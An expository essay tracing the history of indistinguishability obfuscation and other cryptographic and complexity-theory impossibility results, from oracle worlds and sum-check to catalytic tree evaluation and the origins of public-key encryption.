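Bilinear maps were well studied by 2013, but maps of higher degree were new, and nobody could prove them secure by assuming that a familiar problem was hard. Cryptographers could show that an attacker limited to adding, multiplying and testing for zero would not break the obfuscation. But a real attacker also has the encodings and can do anything with their raw bits. The 2001 counterexample had relied on the same difference between using a program and having its code. The scheme was also too slow to be practical, and one early implementation turned a circuit of 16 OR gates into 31 gigabytes.

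### Attacks and repairs

The attacks exploited the test for zero. Every known multilinear map revealed something about the hidden calculation when a user ran that test, the researchers told Quanta Magazine (*Computer Scientists Achieve ‘Crown Jewel’ of Cryptography*, 2020). An attacker could combine these leaks from many calculations to solve for the secrets.

Some of the repairs were patches to a broken scheme. Jean-Sébastien Coron, Tancrède Lepoint and Mehdi Tibouchi published a multilinear map based on whole numbers in 2013. After another team broke it, the three published a modified version in 2015, but further attacks broke that version before the end of the year. In their survey, Jain and colleagues describe repeated cycles of attacks and fixes across the field. Many constructions were only conjectured to be secure, and others relied on assumptions invented to make their proofs work.

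However, the damage was mostly to the maps. A theorem of the form "if secure multilinear maps of this kind exist, then iO exists" remains true even if someone breaks every known map. Researchers could therefore make progress by weakening the theorem's assumptions, even while they had nothing secure that satisfied them.

### Lowering the degree

Before 2016, constructions of iO needed multilinear maps whose degree grew with the size of the program. Lin (2016), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Constant-Degree Graded Encoding Schemes*, gave a construction that uses maps of one fixed degree for programs of any size. Lin and Vaikuntanathan (2016), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from DDH-like Assumptions on Constant-Degree Graded Encodings*, then gave a proof from a simpler assumption about such maps. Neither paper stated the degree. Ananth and Sahai, in *Projective Arithmetic Functional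 Encryption and Indistinguishability Obfuscation From Degree-5 Multilinear Maps*, put it above 30 in their abstract and above 100 in their introduction.

Ananth and Sahai brought the degree down to 5, and Lin did the same independently. Ananth and Sahai also said this work could stop at degree 2, where iO would need only bilinear maps. Cryptographers had used those for years without finding weaknesses like those in the newer maps. They called degree 2 the "dream" goal but made clear that it was far off, and noted that the simpler assumption of Lin and Vaikuntanathan was false for every multilinear map proposed by then.

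The technique then in use could not go below degree 5. The constructions relied on a pseudorandom generator, a function that expands a short random string into a longer one that looks random. If each output bit depended on L input bits, the construction needed a multilinear map of degree L, and no generator with enough expansion exists for L below 5. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Trilinear Maps and Block-Wise Local PRGs* (Lin and Tessaro, 2017) avoided this limit by grouping the input bits into blocks and letting each output bit depend on a few whole blocks. With three blocks per output bit, a map of degree 3 was enough.

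In 2017, Lin and Tessaro proposed a candidate that would have completed the project using generators with a blockwise locality of 2. Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan (2017) proved in *On the Non-Existence of Blockwise 2-Local PRGs with Applications to Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that the generators it needed do not exist. That left the required degree at 3, which was useless in practice because the only known maps of degree 3 were the ones researchers had proposed for higher degrees, and the same attacks broke them. Lowering the required degree from above 30 to 3 had not produced a secure construction.

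Several researchers told Quanta Magazine how discouraging these years were. Barak recalled worrying that iO was a mirage and feeling that "maybe this whole enterprise is doomed." Shafi Goldwasser, a leading theorist, said some "zealots" kept working on it, but fewer each year. Lin said the team had been stuck at degree 2 for a very long time, and Sahai described a graveyard of failed ideas. When Aayush Jain, then Sahai's student, gave a talk on iO in Japan in 2018, a puzzled listener said he thought iO didn't exist. Sahai later said in an NTT Research announcement that the field's foundations in those years were "quite frankly a mess".

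All of them were looking back after the problem had been solved, and Quanta's main sources were the people who solved it. Their accounts show that informed researchers found the situation bleak, but we can't infer from them how often people in an equally bleak situation are right to continue.

### The 2020 construction

Jain, Lin and Sahai, working with Prabhanjan Ananth and Christian Matt, got past degree 3 by letting the user see some of the values in the calculation. The polynomials could then have a higher degree overall, as long as they had degree 2 in the values that stayed hidden. Researchers could build this compromise, which Quanta calls degree 2.5, securely from bilinear maps.

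It needed a special pseudorandom generator with a partly public seed. The output had to look random even to someone who saw the public part, and it had to be computable by polynomials of degree at most 2 in the private part. Attackers broke some of the early proposals. Jain and colleagues write in their survey that studying the limits of those attacks helped them design better generators, but for a time the replacements still rested on new assumptions.

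Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, built the generator from familiar parts. They begin with an ordinary generator G, each of whose output bits depends on a fixed number of input bits. They mask its seed σ by computing

b = sA + e + σ (mod p),

where A is a random public matrix, s is a secret vector, and e is a vector of errors that are nearly all zero. By a standard assumption, sA + e looks random, so publishing A and b does not reveal σ.

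Since e is mostly zero, b − sA equals σ in most positions, so evaluating G on it gives mostly correct output. The private seed contains extra data for correcting the few mistakes. This calculation still has too high a degree in s, above 2, so the private seed also stores precomputed products of the entries of s. This leaves at most one multiplication of private values in each term. Because s is short, the stored products take up less space than the output.

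The security of the whole obfuscator follows from four assumptions:

- Bilinear groups: given gˣ and gʸ, nobody can efficiently tell gˣʸ from a random element of the group, even when a bilinear map is available.
- Learning with errors: a system of linear equations looks random if every equation contains a small error.
- Learning parity with noise: a system of linear equations looks random if most equations are exact and a few contain large errors.
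- Local generators: a pseudorandom generator can produce substantially more bits than it receives even though each output bit depends on a fixed number of input bits.

The construction requires a strong form of each assumption, in which even attackers with far more than ordinary computing time fail. The survey reduces the number of assumptions to three by dropping learning with errors and using a related assumption about bilinear groups.

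Researchers had proposed all of these for purposes unrelated to iO. Quanta identifies learning parity with noise as the least studied, but it is closely related to a coding theory problem from the 1950s. This history is the main difference from the earlier candidates, for which attacks on iO had often been the first serious test of the underlying assumption. Anyone who breaks the 2020 construction has to solve a problem that other cryptographers already had reasons to attack.

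### What the weaker goal recovered

iO turned out to be far more useful than its definition suggests. Witness encryption is the simplest example. It locks a message so that anyone with a solution to a given puzzle can read it. The sender obfuscates a program that checks a proposed solution and outputs the message if the solution is correct. If the puzzle has no solution, the program never outputs anything, whatever message it contains. Programs containing different messages of equal length then compute the same function, and iO makes them indistinguishable, so the message stays secret.

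The same kind of argument resolves the puzzle about the banking program. A harmless equivalent program often appears only in the security proof. It may contain information the real user lacks, or work only in an imaginary situation an attacker cannot distinguish from the real one.

With these methods, cryptographers have used iO, together with one-way functions or similar assumptions, to recover most of what they had wanted from the virtual black box. They can build public-key encryption, although not by Diffie and Hellman's method of obfuscating an arbitrary cipher. They can also build encryption that allows unlimited computation on encrypted data, functional encryption, in which different keys reveal different facts about the same message, and deniable encryption, which lets a sender plausibly claim to have sent a different message. The survey also lists multilinear maps, which had failed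 as a foundation for iO, among the tools that can now be built from it.

The virtual black box is still impossible. The 2001 programs reveal their secrets under any obfuscator, including iO, and nobody can safely publish an obfuscated version of an arbitrary encryption or signing program. A user has to design the program so that a suitable equivalent exists, and then prove that it does.

Companies would like to watermark a program to identify its buyer without changing what the program does. Barak and colleagues showed that this cannot work if the weaker goal, efficient iO, is achievable. An attacker can obfuscate the marked program, and the result looks like an obfuscation of the unmarked program padded to the same length, so no one can find the mark. This argument does not apply to watermarks that slightly change the program's behaviour. iO is also an obstacle to any general method of determining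 what a neural network computes, since a network is also a program.

### The standing of iO in 2026

The 2020 result showed that iO is possible in theory if its assumptions hold, but it did not produce a usable obfuscator. The construction requires several complicated transformations, and Jain and colleagues list practical efficiency as a major open problem. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Schneier on Security, 2020), the security expert Bruce Schneier welcomed it as an amazing theoretical result based on sensible assumptions, but objected to the breathless press coverage. Programmers' own methods have also fallen short. In a 2021 contest for practical obfuscation, attackers broke all 97 entries before the contest ended.

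The best-understood threat to the construction is a quantum computer, which could break the assumption about bilinear groups in polynomial time. Other cryptographers have proposed versions of iO meant to resist quantum attacks. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several, including one from 2025. The 2025 version's security proof relies partly on the hardness of a new problem called Equivocal LWE, and the history of iO from 2013 to 2019 is a reason to wait until people have tried to break it.

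A quantum form of iO also faces a new obstacle, described in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026). The paper concerns proofs that use an attacker as a black box. Such a proof sends queries to any program that breaks the scheme and uses the answers to win a game assumed to be unwinnable. The argument describes an attacker with unlimited computing power and an efficient imitation that the proof's queries cannot distinguish from it. If the proof works with the real attacker, it must also work with the imitation, so an efficient program can win the game and the assumption is false. This rules out black-box proofs, but a proof that used the attacker's inner workings could still succeed.

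AI systems have also begun to find attacks on encryption. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview discovered attacks on a simplified version of the AES cipher and on a scheme that the US standards institute NIST was evaluating as protection against quantum computers. In August 2026, researchers who acknowledged AI assistance published an attack on McEliece, an encryption scheme that had survived nearly 50 years. Their preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below NIST's security threshold.

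McEliece is the most relevant of these to iO, because its security and learning parity with noise both depend on the difficulty of decoding error-correcting codes. But McEliece's code has a hidden structure that the random codes in learning parity with noise lack, so an attack that recovers a McEliece key may not work against both. None of these results disproves an assumption behind the 2020 construction. They still make a long record of failed human attacks less reassuring than it was in 2020, because AI can now search for weaknesses on a scale that the field's few thousand researchers could not.

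AI Frontiers also considers the more drastic possibility that all public-key encryption is breakable even though one-way functions exist. Public-key schemes depend on a small number of highly structured problems, and a sufficiently powerful mathematical method might solve them all. If all public-key encryption were breakable, iO could not exist, because iO and one-way functions together would give secure public-key encryption.

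## Impossibility results that covered less than people thought

The 2001 theorem on obfuscation still holds, and cryptographers made progress by pursuing a weaker goal. In several other parts of theoretical computer science, researchers got around an impossibility result without weakening their goal. Those theorems were correct, but they ruled out a particular approach, and people had thought they ruled out the goal itself.

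### Oracle worlds

A logical formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. That choice is a short proof that can be checked quickly. Nobody knows how to give an equally short proof for every unsatisfiable formula, and a list of all the failed choices is exponentially long. Unsatisfiability belongs to coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs.

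In 1985 two groups of researchers introduced interactive proofs, which replace the written proof with a conversation. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has an ordinary computer and can toss coins. If the statement is true, some prover must be able to convince the verifier, and if it is false, no prover may have more than a small chance of doing so. Suppose a prover wants to show that no relabeling of points would make two networks identical. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels and asks which one it was. If the networks are the same apart from their labels, the prover can only guess, and will answer correctly in all of twenty rounds about once in a million attempts.

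It seemed unlikely that questioning a prover would help a verifier confirm that a formula is unsatisfiable. The evidence came from an oracle world, an imaginary setting also used to show one of the barriers to resolving P versus NP. Every machine in an oracle world can ask an oracle whether any string belongs to some fixed set A and get an instant answer. A proof relativizes if it works in every such world, and nearly all proofs known at the time did. A statement that is false in even one oracle world therefore has no relativizing proof.

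Fortnow and Sipser (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, described an oracle world in which some coNP problems have no interactive proof. The oracle answers whether a given string is in a set A. Suppose A contains no string of length n, and a prover convinces the verifier of this. The verifier has time to ask about only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ possible strings, so there is some string x that it almost never asks about. Adding x to A makes the claim false, but the same prover still convinces the verifier, which almost certainly doesn't check x. By choosing A to defeat one verifier after another, Fortnow and Sipser built a single world in which every verifier fails. They then conjectured that some coNP problems have no interactive proofs in the real world either.

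In December 1989 Lance Fortnow and three others announced by email that every coNP problem has an interactive proof. Noam Nisan had found a version with several provers, and Carsten Lund, Fortnow and Howard Karloff reduced it to one. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) gives the details. Adi Shamir almost immediately extended the result to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. A computer with that much memory can also calculate the best prover's chance of success, so the problems that have interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE (IP = PSPACE).

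### Checking a sum without adding it up

The new method turned formulas into polynomials, with 1 for true and 0 for false. NOT x becomes 1 − x, x AND y becomes xy, and x OR y becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The resulting polynomial equals 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false, so summing it over all combinations of 0s and 1s counts the satisfying assignments. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the sum is 0. Unlike the formula, the polynomial also has values at inputs such as 10 or 57, and the sum-check protocol uses these to catch a lying prover.

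Let g(x, y) = x + 2xy, with arithmetic modulo 101, meaning that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. At the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), g equals 0, 0, 1 and 3, which sum to 4. Suppose a prover claims the sum is 5.

1. The verifier asks for the polynomial in x that remains after adding over y. The correct answer is g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 4x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, which would expose the lie. The prover sends 1 + 3x instead, whose values add up to 5.
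2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and substitutes it for x. The prover's polynomial gives 31, while the correct one gives 40. The prover now has to defend the claim that g(10,0) + g(10,1) = 31.
3. The verifier asks for g(10, y) as a polynomial in y. The correct answer, 10 + 20y, has values at 0 and 1 that add up to 40, so the prover lies again and sends 10 + 11y, whose values add up to 31.
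4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, for y. The prover's polynomial gives 87. The verifier now computes g(10,7) directly and gets 150, which is 49 modulo 101. The two numbers differ, so the verifier rejects the claim.

Since g has degree one in each variable, the verifier accepts only straight lines, and two different lines meet at no more than one point. The prover in the example would have escaped detection if the verifier had picked 1 for x or 0 for y. No strategy gives a lying prover more than a 2 in 101 chance of escaping. With n variables, degree at most d in each, and a prime modulus p, the chance is at most nd/p, which a large p makes negligible. To test unsatisfiability, the verifier also chooses p larger than 2ⁿ, so that a positive number of satisfying choices cannot leave remainder 0 when divided by p.

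The protocol saves no work with two variables, but with a hundred, it lets the verifier replace the 2¹⁰⁰ evaluations of g needed for direct addition with a hundred short rounds and one evaluation.

The protocol fails in Fortnow and Sipser's world because a formula there may contain queries to the oracle, which answers only for strings of 0s and 1s and so gives no value at x = 10. Some polynomial of degree one in each variable agrees with the oracle on every string of 0s and 1s, but in general the verifier cannot find its value at other points without querying exponentially many strings. Fortnow, in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, tested this explanation by adding the polynomial's values to the oracle, and found that IP = PSPACE then holds. Others had suggested that the important property was a verifier's ability to check a computation by looking at small pieces of it, but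 Fortnow showed that this property does relativize once machines can query the oracle in a more sensible way.

Progress required dropping the assumption that a proof may use a computation only through its answers on ordinary inputs. When Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay published the first oracle results in 1975, they pointed out that these limited only the techniques then known. Anyone could have identified the assumption beforehand, but finding a useful technique that avoided it was much harder. According to Fortnow, complexity theorists proved hundreds of results over nearly two decades, and all of them relativized except some about interactive proofs. That record made the 1988 conjecture reasonable, but it reflected the techniques people had, and the oracle theorem added no evidence about what is true without an oracle.

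Oracle worlds can still differ from ours in this way. Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) describes a new oracle world in which quantum computers can efficiently solve a problem that has no interactive proof. This cannot happen in the real world, because PSPACE contains every problem that quantum computers can solve efficiently.

### Using the verifier's program

Zero-knowledge proofs convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers make this precise with a simulator, an efficient program that produces fake conversations without knowing the prover's secret. For any program the verifier might run, there must be a simulator whose conversations the verifier can't tell from real ones. The verifier then learns nothing from a real conversation that it couldn't have generated itself.

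The usual simulator treats the verifier as a black box that it can rewind. Suppose the verifier asks one of two questions, and the simulator can prepare an answer to either but not both. The simulator guesses which question will come and starts again if it is wrong, which takes two attempts on average. But a lying prover can make the same guess, so one question is not enough to catch it. The verifier could ask forty questions one after another, but that makes the conversation long. If it asks them all at once to keep the conversation short, the simulator would need about a trillion attempts to guess them all.

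Oded Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk proved in 1990 that a protocol with a fixed number of rounds, a negligible chance of error, and a verifier that sends only random bits cannot have a black-box simulator unless the problem is easy enough for the verifier to solve without help. Their argument uses a verifier that generates each question by scrambling all the messages so far with a secret key. Whenever the simulator rewinds and changes a message, it gets a new question that looks random.

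The simulator is now in the same position as a dishonest prover, so a dishonest prover can use it. The prover runs the simulator, guesses which attempt in each round will end up in the final conversation, and forwards those messages to a real verifier. If the simulator makes up to t attempts in each of c rounds, the prover guesses every round correctly about once in tᶜ tries. For a fixed c, the prover then succeeds far too often for a protocol with negligible error. The protocol can avoid this only if the simulator fails on false statements, but then anyone could run the simulator to find out whether a statement is true.

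Cryptographers took the theorem to mean more than this. Boaz Barak, one of the seven authors of the obfuscation theorem, said in a 2004 talk at Princeton that such a scheme "was conjectured not to exist" because black-box techniques could not produce it. In 2001 he had constructed one. Its main steps are:

1. The verifier sends a randomly chosen hash function, which turns a string of any length into a short fingerprint.
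2. The prover sends a commitment z, which works like a sealed envelope. An honest prover seals something meaningless.
3. The verifier sends a long random string r.
4. The prover proves that either the original statement is true or z contains the fingerprint of a program that outputs r when given z. This proof does not reveal which of the two is the case.

A dishonest prover has to seal the envelope before seeing r, so it has almost no chance of sealing a program that outputs r. The simulator has the verifier's program and seals the fingerprint of that program. The program outputs r when given z, so the simulator can complete step 4 honestly without a proof of the original statement. The final proof has to be of a special kind that stays short however long the verifier's program runs.

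Goldreich and Krawczyk's theorem assumes that a simulator can do nothing with the verifier's program except run it. The definition of zero knowledge has no such restriction and lets the simulator depend on the program in any way, so this assumption was easier to spot than the one behind the oracle results. People trusted it because code is hard to understand, which is also why obfuscation had looked possible. In *Non-Black-Box Techniques in Cryptography*, Barak describes the intuition as "the only useful thing one can do with a program is to execute it". But Barak's simulator only has to prove a statement about the program, which it can do without understanding it.

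There was also an early sign that the assumption could fail. In the late 1990s, Satoshi Hada and Toshiaki Tanaka built a zero-knowledge proof whose simulator was not black-box, but it rested on an assumption that, Barak notes, they themselves called unreasonable. Their scheme showed that non-black-box simulation made sense but gave little reason to expect a sound version.

Some consequences seem paradoxical. Barak describes a smart card that proves a statement to anyone who has it. The holder can reset the card and send it any messages, and still learns only that the statement is true. But someone who opened the card and read its program could extract the secret behind the proof. Bitansky (2012) later developed a different method of non-black-box simulation, based mainly on the impossibility of general obfuscation.

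Some limits remain even with access to code. In *Lower Bounds for Non-Black-Box Zero Knowledge*, Barak, Lindell and Vadhan prove limits that hold for every kind of simulator, under assumptions they consider reasonable. They also write that many or even most of the older black-box limits do not carry over to simulators that use code. A reader of a black-box theorem, such as the lower bound for AI debate, therefore has to check separately whether access to the code would help.

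### Working in memory that is already full

The tree evaluation problem is to compute the value at the root of a tree. Each leaf holds a string of b bits. Every other node has a table that gives its value, also b bits long, for each combination of its children's values. The obvious method computes one child's value, stores it, and moves on to the next. While it works deep in the tree, it has to store values at every level above, so it needs about d × b × h bits for a tree of height h with d children per node.

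Stephen Cook and four colleagues proposed the tree evaluation problem as a way to prove that some problems in P, the class that computers can solve in polynomial time, cannot be solved with only logarithmic memory. They conjectured that tree evaluation needs more than that, even on a machine that can make lucky guesses. For some trees with an input of length n, the obvious method uses about log² n bits of memory, and according to *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026), theorists found it plausible that every method would need about that many.

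The lower bounds that Cook and his colleagues could prove applied to restricted programs. One restriction comes from a game in which a pebble on a node means its value is in memory. A player may put a pebble on a leaf at any time, but on a parent only when all its children have pebbles. The number of pebbles needed grows with the height of the tree. They also proved bounds for "thrifty" programs, which look up a node's table only at the true values of its children.

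James Cook and Ian Mertz found an algorithm that does neither. It adds a child's value to a piece of memory that already holds something else, and later removes it. A small example modulo 7 shows why this can work. Suppose a child's value is 5 and its parent's function is squaring, so the parent should get 25, which is 4 modulo 7. The only available memory holds a 3 that belongs to another part of the calculation. The algorithm multiplies the 3 by 1, 2 and 4 in turn, adds the child's value each time, and squares the result:

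(3 + 5)² + (6 + 5)² + (12 + 5)² ≡ 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 (mod 7).

Dividing by 3, the number of terms, gives 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which is 5 modulo 7. The result would be the same if the memory's old value of 3 were any other number, because the multipliers 1, 2 and 4, the three cube roots of 1 modulo 7, make every term that involves the old contents cancel. After each use, the algorithm restores the memory by computing the child's value again and subtracting it.

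In the full algorithm every table becomes a polynomial, much as formulas do in the sum-check protocol, and the same memory serves every level of the tree. The space drops from d × b × h to about

d·b + h·log(d·b).

The algorithm pays for this in time, since it recomputes each child's value over and over.

Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, used this to prove a general result about computation. If a multitape Turing machine, a standard simple model of a computer, takes t steps, another can do the same job in about √(t log t) memory, which is not much more than the square root of the running time. The previous best bound, from 1975, was t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the old bound is about 25 billion memory cells and the new one is about 6 million.

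Williams cuts the computation into blocks of b steps. Redoing a block requires the machine's state at the end of the previous block and the latest contents of the stretches of tape the block uses. These come from a small, fixed number of earlier blocks, so the whole computation becomes a tree with the last block at its root. The tree's height is about t/b, and each node holds about b bits. The obvious method would need b × t/b = t bits, which saves nothing. The Cook–Mertz method needs about b + (t/b) log b, and choosing b close to √(t log t) balances the two terms.

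Williams writes that theorists seem to have believed for decades that no such saving was possible, not even one from t to t⁰·⁹⁹. Michael Sipser had relied on that assumption in a method for removing randomness from algorithms.

The lower bounds covered only algorithms in which memory holding one value cannot help to compute another. The people who proved them had stated this restriction clearly, and the pebble game makes it easy to see. In 2014, a group including Harry Buhrman and Richard Cleve showed that memory full of someone else's data can make a computer more powerful, provided the computer restores the data afterwards. That gave researchers a specific reason to doubt the conjecture six years before Cook and Mertz published their first algorithm for tree evaluation. Williams's use of it was much harder to foresee.

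Williams adds that it was lucky he found his reduction after the Cook–Mertz algorithm. If someone had found the reduction first, theorists would have taken it to show that a much better algorithm for tree evaluation would improve a simulation that had stood for fifty years. He thinks the community, himself included, would probably have called this a "barrier" and might have discouraged work on the problem, even though the mathematics would have been the same. An argument that success would have surprising consequences is only as strong as the reasons for thinking those consequences false.

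In April 2026, *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for tree evaluation that uses log¹⁺ᵉ n space, where e can be any small positive constant. This is close to logarithmic space, which was still not known to be enough. *TIME[t] ⊆ SPACE[O(√t)] via Tree Height Compression* (2025) claims to remove the remaining logarithmic factor from Williams's bound.

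Simulating time t in tᵉ space for every e > 0 would prove that P differs from PSPACE. Williams's method cannot simply be repeated to get there, because at each node it has to evaluate a polynomial version of the block as well as run it. He saw a reason to expect trouble with that evaluation, since a fast enough way to evaluate one kind of polynomial would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow every method of testing satisfiability must be. That reason no longer holds, because Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which also refutes the strong version. The refutation does not by itself provide the fast evaluation that Williams would need.

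### Fair computation between two parties

In 1986 Richard Cleve proved that two people who don't trust each other cannot toss a fair coin by exchanging messages. In a protocol with r rounds, one of them can always shift the odds by an amount on the order of 1/r by quitting at the right moment. Cryptographers concluded that two parties could not compute anything interesting with complete fairness, which requires that neither can learn the answer while keeping it from the other. The theorem does rule out a completely fair protocol for exclusive-or, which tells the parties whether their two bits differ, because the exclusive-or of two random bits is a fair coin. But it doesn't rule one out for AND, because either party can force the answer 0 by choosing 0, so a fair protocol for AND would not yield a fair coin. In 2008 Dov Gordon, Carmit Hazay, Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell gave completely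 fair protocols for AND, OR, and finding out which of two people is richer when the range of possible fortunes is not too large. They dropped the assumption that every useful function is as hard to compute fairly as a coin toss. This assumption was the easiest of those here to find in advance, because anyone could have checked whether a particular function would produce a fair coin, but the question went largely unexamined for 22 years.

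### Barriers that have held

A history of the barriers researchers have overcome leaves out the ones that still stand. P versus NP has had known barriers since 1975 and is still open. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that nobody has a good approach and that he doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof that P differs from NP has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights.

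A reader named Patrick objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. He compared the problem to the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres. Proving that conjecture also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and mathematicians eventually did so with techniques that did not exist when Kepler posed it. Patrick's objection is a good reply to the claim that the task is too large, but Fortnow's more specific point, that existing approaches do not lead to a proof, is still a reason not to expect one soon.

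A closely related problem was solved in November 2026. The permanent of a table of numbers has the same formula as the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computers can find determinants quickly, but since the late 1970s theorists had conjectured that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. This conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Anthropic and then OpenAI released computer-checked proofs of it on the same day.

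Both proofs end with diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from every candidate on a list. Aaronson calls it "the oldest trick in the book" and thinks it is how they avoid the natural proofs barrier. That barrier applies to arguments based on an easily recognized property that most functions have but no easily computed function has. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, a long-running research program that had approached the permanent and determinant through advanced algebraic geometry. Theorists had known about both the barrier and diagonalization for decades, but they lacked a way to combine diagonalization with the right algebra.

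The result does not apply to ordinary computation. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that circuits restricted to addition and multiplication may be much weaker than general ones, and that the proof provides no technique for separating classes such as P and NP. Whether P equals PSPACE also remains open.

Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that barrier theorems rule out one technique at a time, while mathematicians would like to know whether all known techniques together are too weak. He argues that ten years of failed attempts by AI probably would not settle this for a given problem, because AI systems may have missed connections between fields and the companies that run them may have stopped trying.

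## From partial construction to working system: public-key and homomorphic encryption

In the 1960s, nearly everyone who worked on codes assumed that two people could not communicate secretly unless they already shared a secret. James Ellis, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found an argument that this was false. His argument left out a part that a working system would need, and his colleagues took almost four years to supply it. Encryption that allows unlimited computation on encrypted data took about thirty years to develop. In both cases, researchers had to judge the value of a construction that lacked a necessary part.

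### Ellis's three tables

Ellis began to doubt the assumption when he read a 1944 report from Bell Telephone Laboratories about secret phone calls. In the scheme it described, the recipient adds loud noise to the line and subtracts the same noise from what arrives. An eavesdropper with identical equipment hears only the noise. The two callers share no secret, but the recipient takes part in the encryption.

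In *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, Ellis (1970) applied this idea to digital messages. He imagined three enormous lookup tables, M1, M2 and M3, that everyone, including the interceptor, can see.

1. The recipient picks a random key k, looks it up in M1 and sends the result, x.
2. The sender looks up the message p together with x in M2 and sends the result, z.
3. The recipient looks up z together with k in M3, which gives back p.

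The entries of M1 and M2 are in random order, so the interceptor can only try keys or messages one at a time. With 100-bit keys and messages, that takes up to 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. Someone who has M1 and M2 can always fill in M3 correctly, because k determines x, and x and z together determine p.

M2 would need 2²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of attempts an interceptor is supposed to be unable to make. Ellis raised this objection himself and claimed only an "existence theorem". A practical system would have to replace the tables with quick calculations. He thought this was easy for M1, and for M2 by itself, but hard for an M2 that nobody could reverse without k and that still had a practical M3. M2 could meet both requirements if it were easy to reverse for each value of x, but only someone who knew k could find out how.

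The tables showed that such a system was possible in principle, so an impossibility proof could succeed only by showing that every version was too large or needed too much computation. Ellis was also encouraged by the enormous number of functions that would satisfy his conditions, since he needed only one practical set. That argument is much weaker, because almost all functions of that size have no description short enough to use.

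Ellis's colleagues could not find the missing functions. In *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, Cocks (2008) recalls that GCHQ's chief mathematician saw no objection in principle but could not think of an implementation. Several studies between 1970 and 1973 produced nothing useful. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis writes that it was always possible they were trying to break "some subtle law of mathematics".

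### Cocks fills the gap

Clifford Cocks had been at GCHQ for about six weeks in 1973 when a colleague, Nick Patterson, described the problem to him in mathematical terms. Given that description and his background in number theory, Cocks looked for a function that was easy to compute and hard to undo. He worked out the basis of a solution that night. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says it helped that he hadn't realized how many people had already failed, some of whom had thought the idea was crazy.

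In Cocks's *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973), the recipient chooses two large primes, P and Q, and sends their product N to the sender. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N, and sends back the remainder. If the primes are 3 and 11 and the message is 7, then N is 33 and the sender sends 13, the remainder of 7³³. The recipient, who knows the primes, can calculate that the message leaves the same remainder as 13⁷ when divided by 11, which is 7. A similar calculation shows that it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The only number below 33 with both remainders is 7.

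This matches Ellis's sketch part by part. The key k is the pair of primes, M1 multiplies them, M2 raises the message to a power, and M3 uses the primes to undo M2. Ellis had suggested in 1970 that reversing M2 might depend on reversing M1, which here means factoring N.

Nobody had proved that factoring was hard, so Cocks could only compare the recipient's work with the best factoring method he knew, which took about N¹ᐟ⁴ steps. Within a few months, his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different method, based on a commuting pair of encryptions. Williamson accepted in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974) that any encryption method must rely on nobody finding a good algorithm for breaking it. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976), he admitted that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove his own method secure, though he noted that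 ordinary encryption had no such proof either.

GCHQ considered using the methods but decided they required too much computation for the computers of the time. It kept them secret until 1997, so researchers outside the agency had to develop them independently.

### Merkle's puzzles

In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, took a computer security course and proposed a project on how to agree on a key over a public line. His instructor found the description muddled and preferred his other proposal. Merkle dropped the course and kept working on the idea. In 1975 he submitted a paper to *Communications of the ACM*, which rejected it. The referee thought it was outside mainstream cryptography and warned that experience had shown that sending key information unencrypted was dangerous. The journal published a version in 1978.

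Merkle's scheme worked in a limited sense. Suppose Alice makes a million puzzles, each of which takes about a million steps to solve and contains a serial number and a secret key. She sends them all to Bob, who picks one at random, solves it and announces its serial number. They then use the key from that puzzle. An eavesdropper doesn't know which puzzle contains that serial number and has to solve half a million of them on average. Alice and Bob each do roughly a million steps, while the eavesdropper does about half a trillion.

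The referee had restated the assumption that Merkle was challenging, without showing how an eavesdropper could do better. A fair criticism would have been that the protection was too small. If the honest parties do n steps of work, the eavesdropper needs only about n², and a well-funded eavesdropper can often do that much.

Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved in 1989 that no one can build key agreement much stronger than this from an ideal one-way function used only as a black box. In 2009 Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody proved that n² is the best possible protection of this kind. Ellis had hoped for a design that could use any convenient irreversible machine as M1, but suspected it might be impossible. These theorems support his suspicion, but they do not apply to Cocks's method, which relies on a particular property of multiplication.

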